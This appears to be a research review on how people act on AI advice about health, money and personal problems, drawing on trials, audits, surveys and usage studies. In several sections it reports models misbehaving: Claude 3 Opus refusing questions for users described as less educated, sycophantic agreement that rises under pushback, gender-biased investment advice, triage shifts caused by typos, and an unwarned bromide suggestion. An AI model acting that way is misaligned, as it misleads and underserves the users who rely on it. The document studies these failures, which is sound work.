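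The conversations were very short, averaging 1.25 patient messages each. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. Patients rarely mentioned medicines or tests, but the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60% of its replies. It added a warning 87.6% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics, but when it mentioned tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing.

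The changes in treatment matched the direction of this advice, which is good evidence that patients acted on it. But the advice could affect treatment only through a doctor, so the effect of following it can depend on whether the doctor is willing to listen. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input and were largely absent among those who stressed their own authority.

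Patients with access to the chatbot said they were less likely to follow their doctor's instructions, and doctors also rated them as less compliant. The patients' answers are weak evidence, because only 13% of those invited completed the survey and patients with access to the chatbot responded less often. Records of medicines bought and tests completed showed no clear difference. If access to the chatbot does reduce compliance, the formula leaves out a harm, because patients who have already heard other advice may give less weight to good advice from their doctor.

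### How readers judged inaccurate medical answers

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) is often cited as evidence that the public trusts bad medical advice from AI. The researchers took questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers sorted them into high and low accuracy. About 100 people recruited online then read a selection of answers without knowing who had written them, and imagined they had asked the questions themselves. A 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, reports the results.

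| Type of answer | Readers who judged it valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Tendency to follow it, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers said they would follow the less accurate AI answers about as readily as the others, and the differences in the last column could all be due to chance. In the formula, c and w were nearly equal, as they were for the students who discussed reasoning questions with an LLM told to defend false answers. In a separate experiment, people who guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right about half the time.

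The finding is less alarming than it sounds, partly because some of the "low accuracy" answers may not have been wrong. An answer got that label even if one physician called it accurate and the other three answered "maybe". The doctors' answers were also a modest standard. They were short and sometimes hard to follow, and six other physicians who rated both sets without knowing the source found no clear difference in accuracy. So participants were not obviously wrong to trust the AI about as much as these doctors, but they did fail to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones.

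Labels had a more limited effect than at the German savings bank. Telling readers that a doctor had written an accurate AI answer made them trust it more, but the same label had no detectable effect on trust in inaccurate ones. This suggests that some readers sensed a difference in quality, though the experiment was too small to confirm this.

People can reject AI advice when they can see its faults. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that LLMs and human advisers were equally persuasive about everyday moral dilemmas, even though participants considered the humans more trustworthy. When the researchers gave the advice bad justifications, few people adopted it, according to a summary in *Tailored to you* (2026). The readers of medical answers may have done so much worse because a false statement about a drug interaction can look exactly like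 a true one, whereas almost anyone can spot a bad argument about whether to keep a promise.

Those readers were mostly aged 18 to 49, had no symptoms, and reported what they thought they would do. Actual patients might check more carefully or be too frightened to check.

### Advice about health, careers and relationships

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited 2,302 UK adults who broadly matched the national population for a study of whether people follow a chatbot's advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

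That figure is less striking because 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Many of its suggestions must have been easy to follow, and some participants may have said yes to please the researchers, who could not check. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of what was special about advice on personal problems.

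People who discussed health were the most likely to follow the advice (73.0%), ahead of those who discussed relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). Only the difference between health and careers is statistically clear. All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so they must have been calculated on a different base and are useful mainly for comparing topics.

Luettgau and colleagues used another LLM to estimate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice in each conversation was. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, about as often as low-stakes advice. The researchers see this as a warning that users don't become more careful when the stakes are higher. But very few people received advice with the highest stakes, and good advice about a serious matter is worth following, so the experiment could only have shown a failure of judgement if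 some of the advice had been bad.

The trial was designed to keep harmful advice from participants. A filter checked each of the chatbot's replies and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. A later review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and that without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. These rates depend on what counts as harmful, and the researchers built the filter using ratings from professionals who often disagreed with one another. The trial shows that people readily follow advice that is mostly safe, but it provides no estimate of w and therefore no evidence of over-reliance.

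Participants followed the chatbot's advice 77.7% of the time when it had their personal details, up from 73.6% when it didn't. Religious people, younger people and more experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, while education made no clear difference. If less educated people have greater need, the education result counts against the claim about need, but years of schooling are a poor measure of how well someone handles a quarrel or a job search.

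### Did following the advice make people feel better?

After two to three weeks, people who followed the advice reported a larger improvement in well-being than people who didn't, by 0.11 points on the researchers' scale. In the hobby group, the difference was 0.17 points. A gardening tip is unlikely to do more for someone's well-being than good advice about a marriage, so people who act on suggestions probably differ to begin with from people who don't, as the men who faithfully took their placebo did in the heart-disease trial.

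The randomised comparison is more reliable, and it shows no lasting benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how either group would have fared without one. It also measured well-being broadly, and useful advice about a sore knee or a pay rise might not affect someone's mood within three weeks.

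Averages could hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also tracked individual scores on two short questionnaires for depression and anxiety. In each group, about 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse or moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem. The rates were similar whether people had discussed their problems or their hobbies, so the advice probably didn't cause the decline. But one 20-minute conversation is a weak test, because reported cases of harm mostly involve long, repeated use.

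### Few of these studies measured vulnerability

Bean et al., Kopka et al. and Shekar et al. studied the general public. Their participants read about symptoms they didn't have, and a wrong answer cost them at most a few pence. Kopka et al. asked participants about their own health, but their main results combine all participants, whose average age was about 31. These experiments can show that ordinary people struggle to use medical advice, but not whether people who are ill or frightened struggle more.

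An earlier American survey suggests that people in poor health may even need less help with diagnosis. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, asked 5,000 adults to judge medical cases before and after an internet search. People in poor health were better at naming the diagnosis, perhaps because they had more experience of symptoms and doctors. Searching slightly improved diagnosis but made no difference to judgments of urgency. The survey didn't test who follows wrong advice.

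The personal-advice trial came closer to measuring vulnerability, because participants rated how serious their problem was and an LLM also rated it from the conversation. People with problems of moderate severity followed the advice most often. Those who described their problem as very severe followed it least, though 62% of them still did. This counts against the vulnerability claim, at least for safe advice. Severe problems may be harder to act on, or people who have them may have already tried the obvious remedies.

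The researchers also measured depression and anxiety before the conversation, but they used those scores to look for harm afterwards. A more direct test would be to check whether people who began with high scores were more likely to follow the advice. Even that test would leave out people in treatment or in crisis, whom the researchers did not recruit.

In the trials with published results, only the patients at the Chinese hospital were seeking care for themselves. They were 45 on average, 44% were farmers, and 16% were unemployed or retired. Older patients and those without jobs used the chatbot less, so some of the more vulnerable patients may have relied on it too little. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the vulnerable patients who did use it were more easily influenced than others.

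These experiments therefore leave the vulnerability claim largely untested. The clearest test would be to give wrong advice to people it could seriously harm, which no ethics committee should allow. Researchers could instead ask ill or distressed people to judge harmless cases, some with wrong advice, and compare their judgments with other people's. That comparison would still miss one possible source of harm, which is that vulnerable people might get worse answers because of how they describe their problems, even if they trust chatbots no more than others do.

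## Whether different users receive equally good answers

Researchers audit an LLM to test whether it gives some people worse answers than others. They hold the problem fixed, change who appears to be asking or how the question is worded, and compare the answers. An audit estimates a, the share of answers that are right, separately for each group. It can't measure take-up or adherence, because nobody has to act on the answers. In the earlier example of three users, lowering a from 90% to 80% turned the deferential novice's benefit into a loss.

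An audit also needs a standard for what counts as a correct answer. The answer to a science question is the same for everyone, and doctors can usually say whether a patient needs to be seen. But experts don't agree on how much of a pension should be in shares, so two people who receive different portfolios may both have received good advice.

### A lifetime of advice from GPT-5.2

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked a broadly representative sample of 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an LLM, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only a third mentioned a dollar amount.

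The researchers then simulated the lives of 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each simulated year had four steps:

1. The researchers drew a message at random from respondents of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced its figures with the simulated person's.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model converted the answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and put into each kind of asset.
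4. The simulated person did exactly that, and random draws determined the next year's pay, employment and investment returns.

In one example, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping three to six months of essential expenses in cash and investing perhaps 15–25% of pay. The smaller model converted this advice into $17,845 of saving, including $12,445 in diversified stock funds.

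The advice was mostly better than what respondents did on their own. A third of them owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. Almost everyone who followed GPT-5.2 owned shares, mainly through diversified funds, and had more than $10,000 by age 30. After 45, they also reduced the proportion they held in shares as they aged, in line with standard economic theory. But much of this improvement depends on following the advice every year from age 22. When the researchers applied one year's advice to respondents' actual finances, the proportion owning shares rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

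The advice was worse for people who had lost their jobs. Their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice led them to cut spending by about as much, even when they had ample savings. The cut was smaller when researchers wrote a detailed prompt asking for professional advice based on lifetime planning. Adding the missing financial figures to respondents' own messages made almost no difference. To get better advice, a newly unemployed person would apparently have to know what kind of plan to ask for.

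### Whose messages led to less wealth

Choukhmane and colleagues compared groups by repeating the simulation with messages from only one group at a time. Pay, job losses and market returns were the same in each run, so any difference came from the messages and the answers to them.

| Messages from | Compared with messages from | Wealth at 60 | Average proportion in shares | Total saved by 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
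| Women | Men | 4.1% lower | 2.9 points lower | Nearly the same |
| Less financially literate people | More literate people | 4.1% lower | 1.6 points lower | Slightly higher |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | 5.7% lower | 0.4 points lower | 4.3% lower |

These estimates are imprecise. The standard errors in the March version by Choukhmane and colleagues imply that the gap for women could be from about 1% to 7%. The less literate group included everyone who got at least one of five questions wrong, so the gap might be larger for people who know very little about finance. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that less literate people included less information about their finances in their messages and received less personal advice. This resembles the problem of incomplete symptom descriptions in medicine.

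The gender gap could arise because women and men write different messages or because the LLM gives them different advice for the same message. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman". When the label matched the writer's gender, the proportion the LLM recommended putting in diversified shares in a single year was 1.50 percentage points lower for women than for men. The content of the messages accounted for 0.96 points of this gap, or about two-thirds, and the label for the other 0.54. Labels giving the writer's race had no clear effect.

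In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey applies this two-thirds figure to the gap in lifetime wealth. The July version of the study warns against this, because the experiment measured one year's advice and tested only the effect of stating gender explicitly. An LLM may also infer gender from a message or remember it from earlier conversations.

The label affects the advice of more than one model. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, changed only the word "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 LLMs from five companies. On average, the LLMs advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds than men, and the gap persisted across model generations.

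Chance affects the advice any one person receives more than gender does. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same message five times, the recommended proportion in shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, about 12 times the effect of the gender label. But only the label creates a gap between men and women, because it lowers the recommended proportion for women on average, while chance raises it for some women and lowers it for others.

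### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated people always follow the advice, so take-up, c and w all equal 1 in the formula for benefit. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore describe their results as the effect of following advice, not of receiving it. If advice passed through to holdings at the 37% rate found in the Korean pension experiment, the 1.5-point gender difference in one year's advice would produce a difference of only about half a point in holdings.

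Small differences in adherence could matter more than the differences in advice. Suppose that following the advice fully would add $500,000 to a person's wealth at 60, and that following it 10% less would reduce that gain by 10%. The reduction would be $50,000, slightly more than the $46,000 gap between the two literacy groups. If less literate people treated an LLM's advice as they treated free advice in the UK debt experiment, adherence would not widen the gap, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

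The simulation also allows only one message a year, whereas real users can ask follow-up questions and supply what they left out. Less experienced users might catch up as they learn what to ask. But the gap may instead exist because people who are keen to save are more likely to have tried AI, in which case practice would do little to close it.

### When more cautious financial advice is worse

Holding fewer shares also means taking less risk, so a 4% gap in average wealth is not a 4% loss of well-being. Women's messages mentioned debt and safe deposits more often, while men's more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies. A good adviser would take these differences into account. But the simulation gives both groups the same finances and does not include borrowing, so it may make advice that suited a woman with debts look too cautious.

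Women's messages also led to slightly smaller holdings of individual stocks, cryptocurrency and other concentrated investments. In the researchers' model, these investments add risk without improving the return per unit of risk, so in this respect women received better advice than men.

The effect of the gender label is harder to justify. Choukhmane told Vereckey that some differences in advice are reasonable because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. But living longer is not a clear reason to hold fewer shares, since the savings have to last longer. Foltyn and Olsson found that the gap shrank, but did not disappear, when the prompt included more information about the investor. This suggests that LLMs partly use gender as a substitute for facts missing from the prompt. The French robo-adviser also recommended fewer shares to women, but mainly because of their own answers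 about risk. A gap is much harder to defend if it persists after an LLM has received the investor's income, goals and attitude to risk.

### Typing errors and hesitant patients

A typing error in a patient's message should not change an AI model's advice on whether to see a doctor. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes like this affect the advice, using about 200 messages, some from Reddit and some based on invented cancer patients. They altered the messages in nine ways while trying to keep the medical facts the same, and sent them to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. They compared the answers with those to the original messages and, where available, with doctors' judgements.

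LLMs can answer identical messages differently, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened. The table shows the remaining increases for one question, whether the patient could manage at home.

| Change to the message | Answers that changed | Answers that wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 points | 2.3 points |
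| Dramatic wording | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 points | 5.1 points |
| Average of all nine changes | 7.3 points | 4.1 points |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports increases of 7 to 9 percent in advice to manage at home, but in the study those figures include changes in either direction.

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other switches must have corrected mistakes. A model that only became more erratic would also wrongly switch to home care more often, while switching the other way more often too. The result is therefore better evidence of inconsistency than of a bias against treatment. The wrong switches can still mean more harm, because missed visits usually have a larger L than unnecessary ones, so the average L of the wrong answers would rise even if a stayed the same. For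 most of the nine changes, the models also wrongly advised against a visit more often for women than for men.

Hesitant wording can be relevant, since a patient who "might possibly" have chest pain gives a doctor less information. It is harder to explain why dramatic wording would lead a model to recommend staying at home, since it should, if anything, make symptoms sound more serious. But an LLM wrote both the hesitant and the dramatic versions, and real patients may not write that way.

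The researchers also tested diagnosis using 1,333 cases, some presented as conversations. Each of seven kinds of changes to the cases lowered accuracy by roughly 5 to 9 points. Oddly, putting a case in capitals lowered accuracy about as much as adding typing errors or swapping the patient's gender, so part of the loss may come from something the altered versions shared, such as how the researchers processed them.

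Doctors might be inconsistent in the same way. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four similar models with 36 medical students and concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more. It measured consistency by mutual information, which captures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to another. This is a poor measure for models that almost never recommended managing at home, because a model that gave every patient the same answer would be perfectly consistent but have zero mutual information. The rarity of that recommendation also means that these models were generally more cautious than the students, even if changes in wording sometimes made them less cautious.

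### Worse answers for people described as less educated

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography. Each question had a known answer that was correct regardless of who asked. In one comparison, the biographies described people from the United States or Iran and were nearly identical apart from education. The table shows the share of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly.

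| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude 3 Opus did far worse for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's performance hardly changed. With another set of biographies, however, GPT-4 lost two to three points for less educated people. Llama 3 did worse with any biography than with none, even the educated American's, which means that much of its loss was unrelated to education.

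Refusals accounted for some of Claude's drop in accuracy. In a related test, it declined 10.9% of questions that followed the biography of a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography. It refused to tell some less educated users about nuclear power or ovulation, though it answered the same questions correctly for others. A refusal deprives the user of G but, unlike a wrong answer, does not expose them to L.

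The biographies themselves may explain much of the result. One, written in broken English, introduced "Alexei", from a small Russian village. Some of Claude's replies were also in broken English, and one described life "in my village". Claude seems to have sometimes played Alexei instead of answering him, and imitating a man with little schooling would naturally lead to wrong answers on science questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies may be caricatures and that people don't usually introduce themselves this way. However, chatbots that remember personal details could have similar information without the user repeating it.

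All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat of this test on 2026 models. The financial results are more current. Choukhmane and colleagues found the same general strengths and weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Terra as in GPT-5.2.

### Fluency and language in newer tests

More recent studies have examined language without inventing a character. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made about 191,000 variants of real requests for writing help and sent them to 34 open-weight models. The models did not copy users' misspellings, but the least fluent requests received noticeably worse responses than the most fluent ones. These were writing tasks, where a model may reasonably match the user's style, so the result is only indirect evidence about medical or financial advice.

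People who struggle with English can ask in their own language, but the answers may also be less accurate. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), six leading models answered questions about Nigeria less accurately in Nigerian Pidgin than in English, and even less accurately in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. This order roughly matches how much web text exists in each language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports that, on questions unrelated to any particular culture, every model tested did better in English than in any of 13 other languages, including French and Chinese.

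Models don't always answer less accurately in languages other than English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. The difference in accuracy ranged from 0.2 points in favour of Persian to 2.5 in favour of English, and all the differences could be due to chance. The test could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. Some answers changed with the language, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

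Data from the British symptom trial could help test whether less educated people get worse answers because of what they write, which exam questions can't show. The trial recorded participants' education and their messages about cases with known answers. Researchers could send each person's opening message to a current model and compare the accuracy of its replies across levels of education.

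## Surveys, conversation records and case reports

Most of the experiments and audits so far used problems that researchers had chosen, so they could score the advice. Evidence from people's own lives is harder to interpret. A survey can estimate how many people ask AI for advice and how many say they acted on it, but it can't show whether the advice was right. An AI company's conversation records contain the requests and replies, but usually end before the person does anything. A case report can describe one patient in detail and prove that a kind of harm is possible, but not how common it is, because doctors don't write up the people who asked a similar question and came to no harm.

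### Who asks AI about health

In a poll of 1,343 American adults by KFF (2026), a US health-policy organisation, 32% had asked an AI tool about their health in the past year. Uninsured people were more likely than insured people to have asked about mental health (30% against 14%), but no more likely to have asked about physical health. Age may explain some of the gap in mental-health questions, since uninsured Americans tend to be younger, and 28% of adults under 30 had asked about mental health, compared with 8% of those aged 50 or over.

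In KFF's June 2026 poll, about three in ten people used AI for health information at least once a month, with little difference by income or education. Their reasons differed more. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* describes a survey of over 5,500 adults that Gallup ran in late 2025. Among recent users in households earning under $24,000, 32% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Poor access to care raises both the gain from a right answer (G in the formula for benefit), because the alternative is the person's own guess, and the loss from a wrong one (L), because no doctor is likely to catch it.

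Many users did not see a professional after asking AI about their health. In KFF's March poll, 42% of those who had asked about physical health did not follow up with a doctor, and 58% of those who had asked about mental health did not follow up with a mental health professional. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked about physical health and 21% had asked without following up, so about 58% of users under 30 did not see a doctor. The same calculation for mental health gives 57%, about the same as for users of all ages. KFF breaks these figures down only by age, so they don't show whether poorer or uninsured users were more likely to rely on AI alone.

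Many health questions don't need a doctor, so not seeing one is a poor measure of whether people act on AI advice without checking it. Gallup asked more directly, and 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project that this represents 14 million adults. West Health (2026), Gallup's partner in the survey, estimates that 66 million adults have used AI for health advice. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million.

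Presumably, some of the skipped visits were unnecessary and others were dangerous to miss. Of users, 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 11% of recent users said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. But users can misjudge a chatbot, as those in the British symptom trial did, and the 11% would not include anyone who followed unsafe advice without realising it was unsafe.

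People who use AI for health also tend to trust their own ability to judge it. In KFF's June poll, 69% of those who used it at least monthly were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of other adults. People with degrees and high incomes were also more confident. KFF didn't test whether they could, so the poll doesn't show whether their confidence was justified. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of Americans said that AI-generated information in general was easy to verify.

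### Who asks AI about money

In spring 2026, Gallup surveyed American adults about financial guidance in partnership with Edward Jones, a financial services firm that sells advice from human advisers. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) gives the sample size as 5,075. Three-quarters of the adults had sought guidance in the past year, and 18% of those had used AI.

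Gallup also classified people as financially "fulfilled", "conflicted" or "stressed", according to how well their finances supported the life they wanted and whether they felt secure and in control. The table shows figures for the fulfilled and stressed groups from Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, as percentages of those who had sought guidance.

| Source of guidance | Financially stressed | Financially fulfilled |
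|---|---|---|
| AI | 21% | 15% |
| Professional adviser | 14% | 60% |
| Family | 43% | 19% |
| Friends | 28% | 13% |

Stressed people were only slightly more likely to use AI, but far less likely to have a professional who might correct a bad answer. Age could explain much of both differences if younger adults are more often stressed. Among adults who sought guidance, about a quarter of the youngest had used AI and 14% had used an adviser, compared with 7% and 55% of baby boomers.

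Estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice depend heavily on the question. Gallup's figures imply that about 14% of all adults had used it for guidance in the past year. NPR's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports a survey of 4,000 people by the data company J.D. Power, in which 40% had used it to help manage their finances over three months. Some people who ask a chatbot to explain a bill or draw up a budget may not consider that guidance.

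In the UK, the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. While 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output, 86% understood the need to check the sources an AI refers to. At least 24% must therefore have held both views, so what people consider acceptable in a survey is a weak guide to what they do.

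### A company's finding about unchecked answers

The most direct figures on acting on AI answers without checking them come from a survey by Evergreen.ai, which sells AI financial advice. *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers* (Almazora, October 2026) reported that the company surveyed 1,981 Americans who make or share their household's financial decisions. Among people with a financial adviser, 63.8% had asked AI about their money in the past year, and 41.9% of those users had acted on an answer without checking it. Among people without an adviser, 38.5% had asked AI, and 14.4% of those users had acted without checking. So about 27% of all the people with advisers had acted on an unchecked answer, compared with fewer than 6% of those without.

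If that is right, it counts against the vulnerability claim, because people with advisers tend to be wealthier and better able to recover from a mistake. Evergreen.ai suggests that people used to professional guidance may treat a chatbot as another adviser. They may also have more financial decisions to make, and so more chances to act on an answer. Careless respondents could produce the same pattern by ticking "yes" to having an adviser, using AI and acting without checking. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that people want AI advice and trust ordinary chatbots too easily.

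Self-reports of following AI advice need a comparison group. Evergreen.ai found that 77.8% of AI users said they had acted on what they were told, but in the UK trial of personal advice, most people who had only discussed their hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions.

### How Anthropic graded deference and vulnerability

Conversation records avoid the problem of faulty memory. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic examined about 639,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from spring 2026. In roughly 6% of them, users asked for personal guidance, meaning what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 27% concerned health and 11% personal finance. Some users said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't afford or reach a professional. The company acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's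 mind or whom users would have asked instead.

In a larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user truly values or does next.

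A small Claude model first filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as those about technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on each kind of distortion and on four conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as the user being vulnerable or treating Claude as an authority. The table summarises the scales most relevant to deference and vulnerability.

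| Grade | Handing over decisions | Treating Claude as an authority | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | User keeps full control | Claude is a tool or an equal | Stable, with adequate support |
| Mild | User asks for input but decides | User defers on particular subjects | Some stress, but coping well |
| Moderate | User regularly hands over some important decisions | User regularly ranks Claude's judgement above their own | Acute distress, major upheaval or impaired judgement |
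| Severe | User hands over many decisions in different parts of life | User submits to Claude completely | Acute crisis or immediate danger |

Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Severe potential for distorting beliefs, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in about one in 1,300 (0.076%). Severe cases of users handing over decisions were rarer still, but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustration. At that volume, these rates would mean about 300,000 daily conversations with severely vulnerable users and 76,000 with severe potential for distorting beliefs.

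### Vulnerability and disempowerment rose together

The more vulnerable the user appeared, the more often the conversation showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions. Among those conversations, signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values were also more common when the user appeared more vulnerable. This second link was stronger for users who treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it.

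Among records of real use, this comes closest to supporting the vulnerability claim, but the measure combines the user's deference with the quality of Claude's replies. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by flattering them and agreeing with what they already thought. A vulnerable person might therefore score highly because Claude gave them a worse answer, even if they were no more inclined than anyone else to follow it.

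Distressed people who push for a particular answer may also be more likely to get it from Claude. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Claude agreed with or praised users excessively in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

The subject of a conversation could also explain part of the link with vulnerability. People discussing a breakup reveal their distress and ask what to do, whereas someone equally distressed who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet may show neither distress nor deference. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Long conversations give users more chances to show both vulnerability and deference, and the same model graded both from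 the same transcript, so length and grading could also contribute to the link.

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's grades fell within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except those a human graded "severe", so the result is weak evidence that Claude grades severe cases accurately.

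Signs of actual harm were rarer than signs of potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action that did not fit their values. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and later told Claude they regretted it. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, since most people who regret following advice won't come back to tell the chatbot. But grading mistakes could also make the figures too high. If the grader wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 5,500, that alone would produce the 0.018%.

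In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated positively more often than average. So were those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Positive ratings were less common than average only when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. These signs often included regret.

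### OpenAI's figures on distress and emotional reliance

OpenAI counts users instead of conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups overlap, so their sum would count some people more than once.

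These figures show that many people in serious distress talk to ChatGPT, but not that it caused their distress or that they follow its advice. The figures are also uncertain because signs of such distress are rare. OpenAI explains that its system has to flag some people who are not at risk to catch a useful share of real cases, just as a test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

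The company also estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that broke its guidelines in such conversations by 65% to 80%. Outside clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If the improvement is real, distressed users now receive fewer bad answers, which would reduce harm even if they follow bad advice as readily as before.

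OpenAI and researchers at MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The New York Times reports that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have worsened these outcomes, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have used ChatGPT more.

AI companies usually study conversation records themselves and choose what to publish. Anthropic has begun to let outsiders analyse its data. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each examined roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The company believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by external researchers.

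### A man who replaced table salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to leave, and doctors held him for psychiatric treatment. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

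The poisoning is beyond reasonable doubt. The man told his doctors that for three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, bought online, to remove chloride from his diet. His blood test and recovery support that account.

ChatGPT's part in the case is less certain. The man said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, but his doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride could be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. ChatGPT also didn't ask why they wanted to know. He could have received a similar answer, but the doctors' test doesn't show that he did. They think the advice he read was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. If so, it might have been correct for that purpose, and the mistake was to apply it to food.

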